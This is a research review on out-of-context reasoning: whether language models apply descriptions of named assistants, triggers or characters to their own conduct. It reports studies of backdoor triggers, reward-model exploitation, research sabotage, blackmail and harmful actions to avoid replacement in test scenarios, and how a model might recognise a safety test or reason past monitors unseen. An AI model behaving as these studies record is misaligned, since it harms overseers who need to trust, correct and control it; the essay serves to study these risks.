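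The reinforcement learning experiment offers better evidence that a model can link a behavior to a name. *Taken out of context* says in its main text that the trained models tended to answer in German as other chatbots too, but the measurements in its appendix show only a small increase. The rise in German was about a tenth as large for Barracuda, an auxiliary chatbot described as speaking French, as for Pangolin, and smaller still for Narwhal, which spoke Spanish in this experiment. However, every training prompt included Pangolin's name, so the reinforcement learning itself may have created the link.

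A constant vector can also produce behavior that depends on the prompt. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to take risks only when a trigger appeared. Adding one fixed vector at the end of every prompt made it do this almost perfectly on new examples. The team's preliminary explanation is that the vector changes which earlier tokens the network attends to, so it has a different effect when the trigger is among them. A chatbot's name could act as the trigger in the same way, so finding a constant vector in a chatbot model would not prove that the model ignored the name.

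Training on documents leaves a constant trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models finetuned on synthetic documents about false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes. The average change in activations on the first few tokens of random web text was enough to reveal the topic. Amplifying this change made the models write about baking when asked for a joke. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the trace, and two of the three models still learned the false facts fairly well.

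Berglund and colleagues had tried the same mixture, but to make finetuning more like pretraining. Even when web text made up 80% of the data, the chatbot score fell only modestly. If the models had relied mainly on a constant trace of this kind, the score should have fallen much further. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the chatbot models had learned more than a general bias toward the topics in their training text.

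Association lies between a constant push and a full lookup. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained five language models on the home cities of invented people and the languages that a fifth of them spoke. For the rest, the models ranked the right language at or near the top. The models also learned arbitrary pairings, such as a country with a programming language, though usually less well. The team showed that even a one-layer transformer can learn such associations between two sets of words.

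This resembles the auxiliary demonstrations, which paired some descriptions with behavior and left the model to extend the pattern. But in Huang and colleagues' data, examples about other people from the same city already included the right answer. No auxiliary demonstration contained a German reply, so the model had to rely on pretraining to connect "answers in German" with replying in German.

Imran and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish association from step-by-step reasoning. If training has only brought a chatbot's name and behavior close together inside the network, the model should recall either one when given the other, but it should fail when a question uses the connection in an unusual way, such as asking which chatbot would not have given a certain reply. A model that retrieves the description and reasons from it could answer such a question.

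Researchers now regularly instill behavior by training models on descriptions of it, with far more text than the 300 paraphrases used in 2023. *AuditBench* (2026) used 40,000 synthetic documents for each behavior it gave its test models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) finetuned the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.5 on invented documents so that it would output a particular marker across many kinds of input. Training that pushes a model the same way on every input could be enough for a behavior that is meant to appear everywhere, but not for a model that has to answer in German as Pangolin and in English as Quokka.

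## Models asked to name their own behavior, its trigger or the character they resemble

The chatbot experiments gave a model a description of a behavior and tested for that behavior. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues instead finetuned models on examples of a behavior, without describing it, and then asked the models to describe themselves.

In one task, the model chose between two options, such as a guaranteed payment and a 50% chance of a larger one. The choice in the training examples was always the gamble, but nothing in them labeled either option as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the finetuned model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in deciding between two lotteries. Other models learned to write insecure code, or to steer a conversation until the user said a secret word,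 and they could often describe these habits too.

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the three tasks on open models and counted the answers that correctly described the trained behavior:

| Trained behavior | Model | Correct self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Gemma 2 9B | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 82% |
| Making the user say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% |
| Making the user say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% |

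The wording of the questions doesn't explain these scores. When the team pushed a model toward taking risks and asked about its code, or changed how it wrote code and asked about risk, only 10–22% of the answers counted as correct.

Self-descriptions can also change with further training. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which is known to make models behave badly in general. The finetuned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and these harmfulness ratings fell after further training reversed the bad behavior.

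However, many of the questions in these tests give a strong hint. For example, "Do you write secure or insecure code?" includes the right answer. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked much vaguer questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics that appeared only for certain prompts. They had trained models to have many habits, such as mentioning tidal pools or always picking the cheapest house. Without help, Qwen 3 models described their habit less than 10% of the time, and this rate stayed flat from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights.

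As with the invented celebrities, the models had stored information that an open question did not bring out. Shenoy and colleagues trained a small add-on to make finetuned models describe their habits, then applied it to models with habits that were not in its training data. Accuracy was 37.7% for the smallest Qwen model and 77.3% for the largest.

A correct self-description is also weak evidence of self-knowledge if it would fit most AI models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things like give in to pushback or lie under pressure. The models predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general, and frontier models showed no detectable advantage. Betley and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because a typical assistant does not tend to gamble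 or write insecure code.

### Naming the trigger

Some of Betley and colleagues' models had a backdoor: they behaved differently when a particular phrase, the trigger, appeared in the prompt. Even when the trigger was absent, these models could sometimes report that their behavior depended on one. But this ability is fragile. Wang and colleagues finetuned a Gemma model to take risks only after a trigger, and it became worse at answering whether it had a backdoor.

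Models found it even harder to state the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues showed a model a response typical of the triggered behavior, asked it to write a prompt that could have led to that response, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. Models given only ordinary finetuning failed to produce it. Betley and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse, because the models were trained to go from trigger to behavior but the question required them to go from behavior to trigger.

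The training loss shows why this case is especially unfavorable. For a request c, a trigger s and a response r, Shen and colleagues' finetuning minimizes

L = −Σₜ log P(rₜ | c, s, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

The trigger appears only to the right of the bar, so this loss never trains the model to produce it anywhere. Training on "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" at least trains the model to produce her name at the start of a text. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model can answer a reverse question only if training made it predict the item that the question asks for.

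The obvious remedy is to add reversed examples, which give the response and ask for the prompt that led to it, trigger included. Betley and colleagues found that this worked for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Shen and colleagues had much less success with an 8-billion-weight Llama and a 7-billion-weight Qwen. They gave each model a request without the trigger, asked it to reason about what its trigger might be, and scored each guess s′ by its overlap with the real trigger:

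score = |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

A perfect guess scores 1. After ordinary finetuning, both models scored 0. Reversed examples raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even when the team took the best of 200 guesses.

Shen and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the necessary reasoning ability and that the triggers in their study, which changed behavior in broader ways, were harder to identify. The form of the question may also have mattered. Betley and colleagues' test closely matched the reversed training examples, whereas Shen and colleagues asked for the trigger in a form that their models had not practiced. Even in the forward direction, small models often fail to use a fact learned with one form of request to answer another, so the two results do not show that size made the difference.

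Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, a program added it to ten requests, and the reward depended mainly on how often the model's behavior changed. After a short period of training, the models abruptly began to name their triggers accurately. Like Gemini's search through the invented celebrities, this method finds the answer by testing candidates in the forward direction. But each test also gives the model new evidence about the trigger, so success doesn't show that the model could have recalled it unaided.

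When a behavior depends on a trigger, a model can fail to name the behavior as well as the trigger. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to bring up a topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a particular code. Asked without the code which topic they had been trained on, the models scored 1.21 out of 5. An add-on similar to Shenoy and colleagues' raised the score to 4.76, but its task was to name the topic, not the code.

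Shenoy and colleagues' own add-on had a similar gap when they tested it on nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. It identified the compliance 57.8% of the time but never mentioned the cipher. They did not find this surprising, because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to predict.

### From distances to a city

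Models can nonetheless identify something that their training data never names. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five others identified only by codes, which were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For example, "City 50337" was listed as 11,800 kilometers from Santiago. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers from the coded city, so the model could not simply name a neighbor. They also added random errors of up to 200 kilometers to the distances.

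After finetuning on about 5,000 examples for each place, the models gave the right name 56% of the time when asked which city a code stood for. They could also use the answer without stating it. The finetuning data didn't mention food, but when the models were asked to pick a common food in City 50337 from five options, four of them from nearby countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

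When GPT-3.5 was instead given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, and wrote out no reasoning, it did no better than its baseline. Reversal tests usually show the opposite pattern, with models succeeding on facts in the prompt and failing on facts in their weights. A model can reverse a fact in the prompt by copying a name from it, but the city task has no name to copy and requires the model to combine many distances.

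The city result conflicts with the reversal curse less than it first seems to, because the question gives the code and asks about the place, as every training example did. Treutlein and colleagues also tested the reverse, naming Paris and asking for its code, but as a multiple-choice question with all five codes among the options. A model could pass by working out which city each code stands for, a method models apparently also used with the invented celebrities.

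A second task comes closer to a reversal. The team trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", always with the input first. The model could often define a function in code, and could also work out which input would produce a given output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse does not apply because the functions are simple and the model already knows how to invert them. A model that has identified "subtract 1" can add 1 to −76 to find the input that produced it, but has no comparable way to calculate who directed *A Journey Through Time*.

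GPT-3.5 did better when it already knew the hidden city well. When the city was Ankara, it tended to answer Istanbul, even after training on distances to other cities in Turkey. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The team chose five famous cities for this reason, so the 56% applies to favorable cases.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both. On three of them, it was no better at the training task, so its advantage there came from inferring and stating what the examples had in common. The two models may differ in more than size, so this is only suggestive evidence about scale.

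### From biographical details to a character

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues tested whether a model would infer an identity for itself. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers about the life of a notorious historical figure, covering details such as his birthplace and taste in music. Each answer was harmless, and none was enough on its own to identify him. The model nevertheless adopted his identity and expressed his views on unrelated subjects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) summarizes another experiment, in which a model that learned to give birds their 19th-century names acted in general as if it came from that century.

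*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first experiment. When asked about its identity, GPT-4.1 answered as the historical figure 71% of the time after two passes through the 90 facts and 99% of the time after five. Identifying a person from details is the inverse search that Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not do.

Berczi and colleagues also gave models the facts in the prompt, without finetuning. Llama 3.3 70B began to answer as the figure after about six facts. Kim, Berczi and Ududec found the same pattern with nine characters and 13 models. The models adopted the character more than half the time after 3 to 10 facts. Adopting a harmless character led to almost no misbehavior, so the harm came from the character rather than the method.

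Berczi and colleagues explain the sharp rise as a choice between possible speakers. On this account, each fact adds to the evidence for one of them:

log odds after k facts = log odds before + Σᵢ log [P(factᵢ | character) / P(factᵢ | assistant)]

Suppose the odds in favor of the character start at 1 to 1,000 and each fact is five times as likely to come from the character as from the assistant. The probability of the character is then 11% after three facts and 94% after six. The calculation works only if the model already has at least a rough estimate of how likely each fact is for that character, which it lacks for a person who is absent from its training data.

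Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) suggest in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that finetuning a model to answer as a character may direct it to one it already contains more than teach it a new one. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various historical figures and named the figure in the prompt during testing. The model took on the identity 98.4% of the time. But when challenged about claims the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, it stood by them only 14.2% of the time, and its internal representation of what is true barely changed.

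### Known identities and new links

These results suggest that a model may be able to name an identity that was common in its training data before finetuning, but not one introduced during finetuning. This would reconcile the successes with the reversal curse. The earlier data mentioned Paris and the historical figure many times, in some sentences with the name first and in others with it last. Daphne Barrington was new, and the finetuning text mentioned her in only one order.

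| Clue | Answer required | Did the model know the answer? | Did it know a link from clue to answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own risky choices | "Risk-seeking" | Yes | Yes | Usually succeeds |
| Distances to a hidden city | Paris | Yes | Yes | 56% |
| Biographical details | Historical figure | Yes | Yes | 71–99% |
| Invented film | Invented director | No | No | 0% |
| Parent's name | Real celebrity | Yes | Usually not | 6% |
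| Triggered behavior | Trigger phrase | Its words, at least | No | Fails |

The last two rows are evidence against the simplest version of the proposal, that familiarity with the answer is enough. Guo and colleagues finetuned Llama on the parents of real celebrities, so the answer to each reverse question was a famous person, yet accuracy was 6%. Models can likewise fail to name a trigger made of ordinary words. The model also seems to need a link from the clue to the answer, and pretraining provides one from a city's location to its name but not from a little-known parent to a star.

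This version fits the other cases better. Finetuning on distances only has to connect a new code to a place the model can already find, not create a link from Europe's geography to Paris. Wang and colleagues similarly hold that finetuning pushes a model toward a concept it already has. No existing concept, however, links a new trigger to the behavior. The reversal curse also does not formally conflict with successful inference from training data. Ma and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, reversing a fact with the help of identity sentences is equivalent to an out-of-context reasoning task.

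Existing links do not guarantee success, though. Terry finetuned two versions of the 32-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 to name favorite sports teams, one with about 100 teams from the American South and the other with about 100 from coastal states. The Southern version was expected to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Both versions' political answers changed, but they resembled each other and leaned in no clear direction. Qwen's training data must have included a great deal about the politics of these regions. But a favorite team is weak evidence of anyone's politics, and some states are both Southern and coastal, whereas the 90 biographical facts all fit one man.

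Berczi and colleagues found that up to 90 examples of old bird names in the prompt had essentially no effect on the model's character, and neither did examples about German cities or Israeli dishes. They suggest that facts in the prompt change the model's character only if they point to a coherent character that is well represented in pretraining. Yet finetuning on the bird names did change behavior, so any prior knowledge the model needs does not have to be about a famous individual.

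The experiments compared here also differ in model, amount of training and type of question. The 90 facts and the 5,000 distances each gave a model many clues to a single answer, whereas most reversal tests give it one description of each person. A cleaner test would first teach a model about two invented people, one in sentences that always put the name first and the other in sentences of both orders. Researchers would then finetune it on first-person answers that match one of them but omit the name, and ask who it is. If success depends on existing links, the model should name only the person it read about in both orders. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

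A model can also take on a character's habits without identifying anyone. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes finetuning GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6 on short stories about invented people, whose names changed from story to story. In one set, helpful characters began talking about bees whenever they were told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. In ordinary conversations afterwards, the assistant tended to mention bees when given such instructions.

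In another set of 6,000 stories, 100 showed a helpful person who gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one, although the stories never stated that an AI would behave this way. The model had to respond to an insult with harmful advice, the same order in which these events occurred in the stories. It did not have to recall a name or state the trigger.

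## Named assistants: from a described name to the model's own conduct

The stories about bees and insults changed an assistant's behavior without mentioning any assistant. By contrast, a statement about a named assistant, such as "Pangolin answers in German", applies to a model only if that model is Pangolin, so the model has to connect the name with itself to act on the statement.

### From a cue to an action

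In an example from Berglund and colleagues, an amnesiac Brad Pitt lacks self-locating knowledge, so he won't take his medication until he learns that he is the man in the newspaper. A nurse can solve this by calling him Mr. Pitt, but calling him the star of *Fight Club* works only if he remembers who starred in it. If nobody tells him who he is, he has to rely on whatever he still knows about himself.

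An assistant with the name N and the described behavior X faces the same steps:

cue in the prompt → "I am N" → "N behaves in way X" → conduct X

Pretraining would not obviously teach a model that it is N. Berglund and colleagues point out that it rewards a model for predicting human documents accurately, not for describing itself accurately. They think a large model might learn what it is anyway, because a picture of the world that includes the model is more accurate than one that leaves it out. Assistant training is a likelier source of this knowledge, since it does reward accurate statements about the model.

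Let p₁ be the probability that the model identifies itself as N, p₂ the probability that it then recalls X, and p₃ the probability that it acts on what it recalls. If b is the rate at which it would do X anyway, then

P(X) = p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁p₂p₃) · b

Suppose that p₁ = 0.95, p₂ = 0.9, p₃ = 0.4 and b = 0. The model then does X 34% of the time. Perfect knowledge of its own name would raise this only to 36%, while perfect reliability in acting on the description would raise it to 86%. The invented chatbots had roughly this profile, since even small models could state the descriptions but rarely followed them. Training can also push a model toward X in every context, even without any of the links, which is why the term b is included and why the frequency of X alone can't show whether the model identified itself as N.

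### Six combinations of text and prompt

Suppose that Latent makes Pangolin, and that the training text always mentions Latent before Pangolin and describes Pangolin's behavior in only one order. The model has to answer without written reasoning. The predictions below are inferences from the experiments on reversal, two-hop questions and chatbots, not measurements. Nobody appears to have tested all six combinations.

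| The prompt gives | Text: "Pangolin answers in German" | Text: "The assistant that answers in German is Pangolin" |
|---|---|---|
| The name | Needs one forward link. Inferred: recall works if the wording varied; acting on it is less reliable | Needs one reverse link. Inferred: almost always fails |
| Only the maker | Needs two hops, both forward. Inferred: usually fails if few documents state the facts | Needs two hops, the second in reverse. Inferred: almost always fails |
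| No identity | Needs "I am Pangolin" from the weights, then a forward link. Inferred: works only if training taught the model its name well | Needs "I am Pangolin" from the weights, then a reverse link. Inferred: almost always fails, even if the model knows its name |

Adding a few sentences in the opposite order would move a case from the right-hand column to the left. If the text mentioned Latent only after Pangolin, the step from maker to name would also need a reverse link. Offering "answers in German" as one of several options probably wouldn't help in the right-hand column, because models that learned the invented celebrities with the description first did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.

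Written reasoning would help most when the prompt gives only the maker and the text puts the name first. The model could write that Latent makes Pangolin, then recall what Pangolin does. In the right-hand column, it would have to go through possible behaviors and recall which assistant has each one until it reached Pangolin. It could do this for a short list of languages, but not for everything an assistant might do.

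### Where a model gets its name

Many deployed assistants belong in the top row, because operators often put the assistant's name in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that this line can determine which name a model treats as its own. They gave GPT-4o pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to match each one with "GPT" or a competitor's name. A score of 1 means that it always favored GPT, and 0.5 means no preference:

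| Version of GPT-4o | GPT against Claude | GPT against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Developer interface, no identity given | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Developer interface, told it is ChatGPT | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Developer interface, told it is the competitor | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT", so the presence of the name alone doesn't explain the preference. The results also held when the competitor was Kingo, an invented model that no training text describes. A single line in the prompt can evidently supply the premise "I am N" for any name N, even a false one. However, the experiment tests only this link, and doesn't show whether a model that favors a name also behaves as documents about that name describe.

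Without such a line, models sometimes supply the wrong name. When Lehr and colleagues asked questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?", GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered that they were Claude 2.0. This is weak evidence because the question presupposes that the model is Claude. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists cases that are harder to dismiss, including Google's Gemini-Pro, which claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, and GPT-4, which identified itself as GPT-3.

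The problem persists in newer models. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to test whether models keep a consistent identity, and found that models naming the wrong company mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies' assistants are often mentioned in text about chatbots, and their replies probably appear in other developers' training data.

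A model that wrongly identifies itself as ChatGPT might apply descriptions of ChatGPT to itself, which would weaken the effect of descriptions that use its real name. GPT-4o's preferences did change with the name it was given, but these studies didn't test whether a model also adopts behavior described under a false name.

Sometimes a model doesn't even write as an AI. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that a model asked to write a diary entry as itself described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it produced AI content in 12 of 25. Diaries are a human genre, so the model may have followed the genre rather than mistaken itself for a human. Even so, the kind of text a model is writing can override the learned fact "I am an AI", and a description of AI behavior would then not apply to what it writes.

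### Tests of self-knowledge

The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD; Laine et al., 2024) was an early attempt to measure this kind of knowledge broadly. According to the summary in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), its tasks ask models to report facts about themselves, recognize text they wrote, identify whether they are in deployment, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. The last task is close to Pangolin's, because the model has to find out something about itself and then act on it.

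In tasks like these, the identity link has to come mainly from training. Laine and colleagues found that chat models did better than their base models on SAD, but not on tests of general knowledge. This suggests that assistant training teaches models something about themselves, though the training may just make them better at answering questions addressed to "you".

Later scores don't show that the problem is solved. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reports 42.4 on the usable SAD tasks for one of Liquid AI's LFM models, and none of the paper's training methods raised that score. Because the score comes from one model, it doesn't show how frontier models perform, and because it covers only selected tasks, it isn't directly comparable with the original results.

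The meaning of a high score is also unclear. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness more contested than that on any other property it reviews. SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, so the dataset may partly measure general ability. A model may also recognize a public benchmark from having memorized it, or describe itself with phrases it learned in assistant training.

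A model can answer many questions about itself by knowing only that it is a language model, without knowing its name. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions of their own behavior had a correlation of only 0.24 with what they did, even when the models saw the exact questions. The models' predictions for capable AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.28 with the same behavior, and other models' answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Text about AI systems in general may therefore affect a model's conduct more easily than text about one assistant.

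### Text about AI systems in general

Samuel Marks and colleagues (March 2025) trained a model on documents describing which kinds of reply are overrated by reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's replies during training. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws, and it then exploited others that it had only read about. Wang and colleagues count this as out-of-context reasoning and describe the resulting behavior as sycophancy.

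Training linked the model to the systems described in the documents. The documents were about a class of AI systems, so the model didn't need to recall a name, and exploiting some of the flaws let it practice behaving like a member of that class. The auxiliary chatbots in the Pangolin experiments had a similar purpose, but they demonstrated other chatbots' behavior. Marks and colleagues' model practiced the behavior in its own replies, which may be why the rest of the description carried over so well.

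Tice and colleagues used the prompt to link their pretrained models to the AI described in the documents. It told the models "You are an AI assistant" and then described a situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6% even on questions with no corresponding documents. Extra documents about badly behaved AI had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the questions they covered and leaving it at 40% on the others.

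Ordinary text about AI also mattered. Removing most of it from the training data lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, so a model can pick up expectations about AI from text that nobody wrote to influence it. But the test is easier than Pangolin's, because a model that chooses between two actions it is shown doesn't have to recall or produce the behavior.

The link may also have had sources other than the prompt. After assistant training, the differences between the models persisted even without a system prompt, perhaps because the training had taught them to treat themselves as AI assistants. The questions also contained strong hints, such as a request to design "your successor model".

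Tice and colleagues also trained a model on 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token, then told the model that it was this character. It chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on unfiltered text. They treat this as some evidence that a model can adopt the conduct described for an identity other than "AI assistant". However, the story-trained model's data also lacked most of the ordinary text about AI, and removing that text lowers the rate by itself, so the name may have contributed little.

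The class a model identifies with could change as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a concern from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, that the problem may get much worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, which pretraining text appears to portray far more negatively. If that happened, a model would behave worse because it understood itself better.

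### Text about one named assistant

*AuditBench* tests the most favorable case in the table. Its training documents described fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4, a model from the invented company Nexus Research, showed some unwanted behavior, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, then showed that behavior when a system prompt told it to act as PRISM-4 and named the maker but not the behavior. It did so much more consistently than the models in the Pangolin experiments succeeded, but it was newer and trained on far more documents. Some of these behaviors can also appear in almost any reply, so a constant push toward them could explain part of the result.

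Developers can avoid the two-hop problem by writing documents that give both the assistant's maker and its behavior. A model can then learn to go directly from one to the other, without combining two facts from separate documents. The instructions for generating training text in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) name the assistant and its maker, and require the document to refer to the model's identity as well as its character.

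Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a deployed model, was much more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario when the prompt gave the AI a random name instead of Claude. The prompt supplied the identity, and training had tied better conduct to the name Claude. But most of that training consisted of conversations, so the comparison doesn't show that descriptions of Claude caused the difference.

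In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues tested descriptions directly by training models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. This training reduced blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better in that scenario. The models then went through some ordinary chat training, which could have helped them apply the descriptions to themselves.

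Yet the models could describe Claude more reliably than they could apply the description to themselves. They gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?". This gap remained when the chat training included excellent answers in line with the constitution, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Training on documents can change a model's conduct far more when assistant training follows it. Li and colleagues measured how often models acting as company email agents took harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Training on documents about the model's specification, then on conversations that demonstrated it, reduced the rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen 3 32B. Neither kind of training alone reduced it nearly as much. Perhaps the documents taught the models how an assistant should behave, and the conversations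 taught them that they were that assistant. But the conversations also gave them practice in behaving that way, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, studied how a model connects described values with its own role. They added short comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents. In these comments, an assistant responded to the text in the first person and cited a constitution. They then trained the models to be assistants. They call the connection between the character in the comments and the trained assistant "persona binding".

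The 3-billion-weight model chose risky actions less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas only if its assistant training resembled the pretraining comments in content and style. Using the same marker to introduce the assistant in pretraining and assistant training mattered little. But some knowledge carried over without examples in the assistant training. When Minder and colleagues removed from that training every example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited the article 21% as often as it otherwise would have, while a model without the pretraining comments never cited it.

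In a smaller version of the experiment, first-person comments helped on a test of the constitution's content, while third-person comments did little better than no comments. This fits the idea that a model needs more than a description of somebody else's values. But first-person comments didn't help when the model wasn't trained on the surrounding documents, so grammatical person can't be the whole explanation.

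### How far the limits protect against text about AI

The argument that these limits provide real protection is strongest for specific facts about a particular model. Suppose a few papers describe a safety test that Latent gives its assistants and explain how to pass it. During the test, Pangolin sees only the questions. It has to recognize the test from them, remember that it is a Latent assistant, and combine these facts with the papers' explanation. Models have failed at similar steps in the controlled experiments on inverse search, two-hop questions and chatbots identified only by an alias. Also, text collected before Pangolin's release would mostly describe its predecessors.

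Training on many documents doesn't guarantee an effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behavior, but the model still became more broadly misaligned after it learned to reward hack. Similar documents did prevent this in earlier Anthropic research described in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, so the result may depend on the model or the training method.

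On the other hand, ordinary development supplies nearly every missing link. The system prompt gives the name, assistant training teaches the model what it is and often who made it, and a shared family name connects a new model to text about its predecessors. Well-known facts appear on the internet in many wordings and in both orders. A model that reasons in writing can write down its maker, then its own name, then the behavior, so that each step is in context for the next. Newer models can also combine some familiar facts without writing anything. Text about AI assistants in general avoids the problem of names, as does fiction about people who resemble the assistant, such as the helpful characters in *Story Imprinting*.

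The evidence supports this second view for general portrayals of AI and for assistants that many people have written about. Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices with text that made up about 1% of the training data, and the prompt only had to mention an AI assistant. The first view remains plausible for facts that appear in only a few documents and in one order, when the prompt doesn't give the name and the model can't reason in writing. A developer who relies on that protection could lose it through a single change, such as turning on reasoning or adding a line to the system prompt.

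The limits may help more with oversight than with prevention. If a model can connect a paper about a safety test with its own situation only by writing out the steps, a person or a monitoring program has a chance to read them. That advantage will shrink as models learn to do more of these steps without writing them down.
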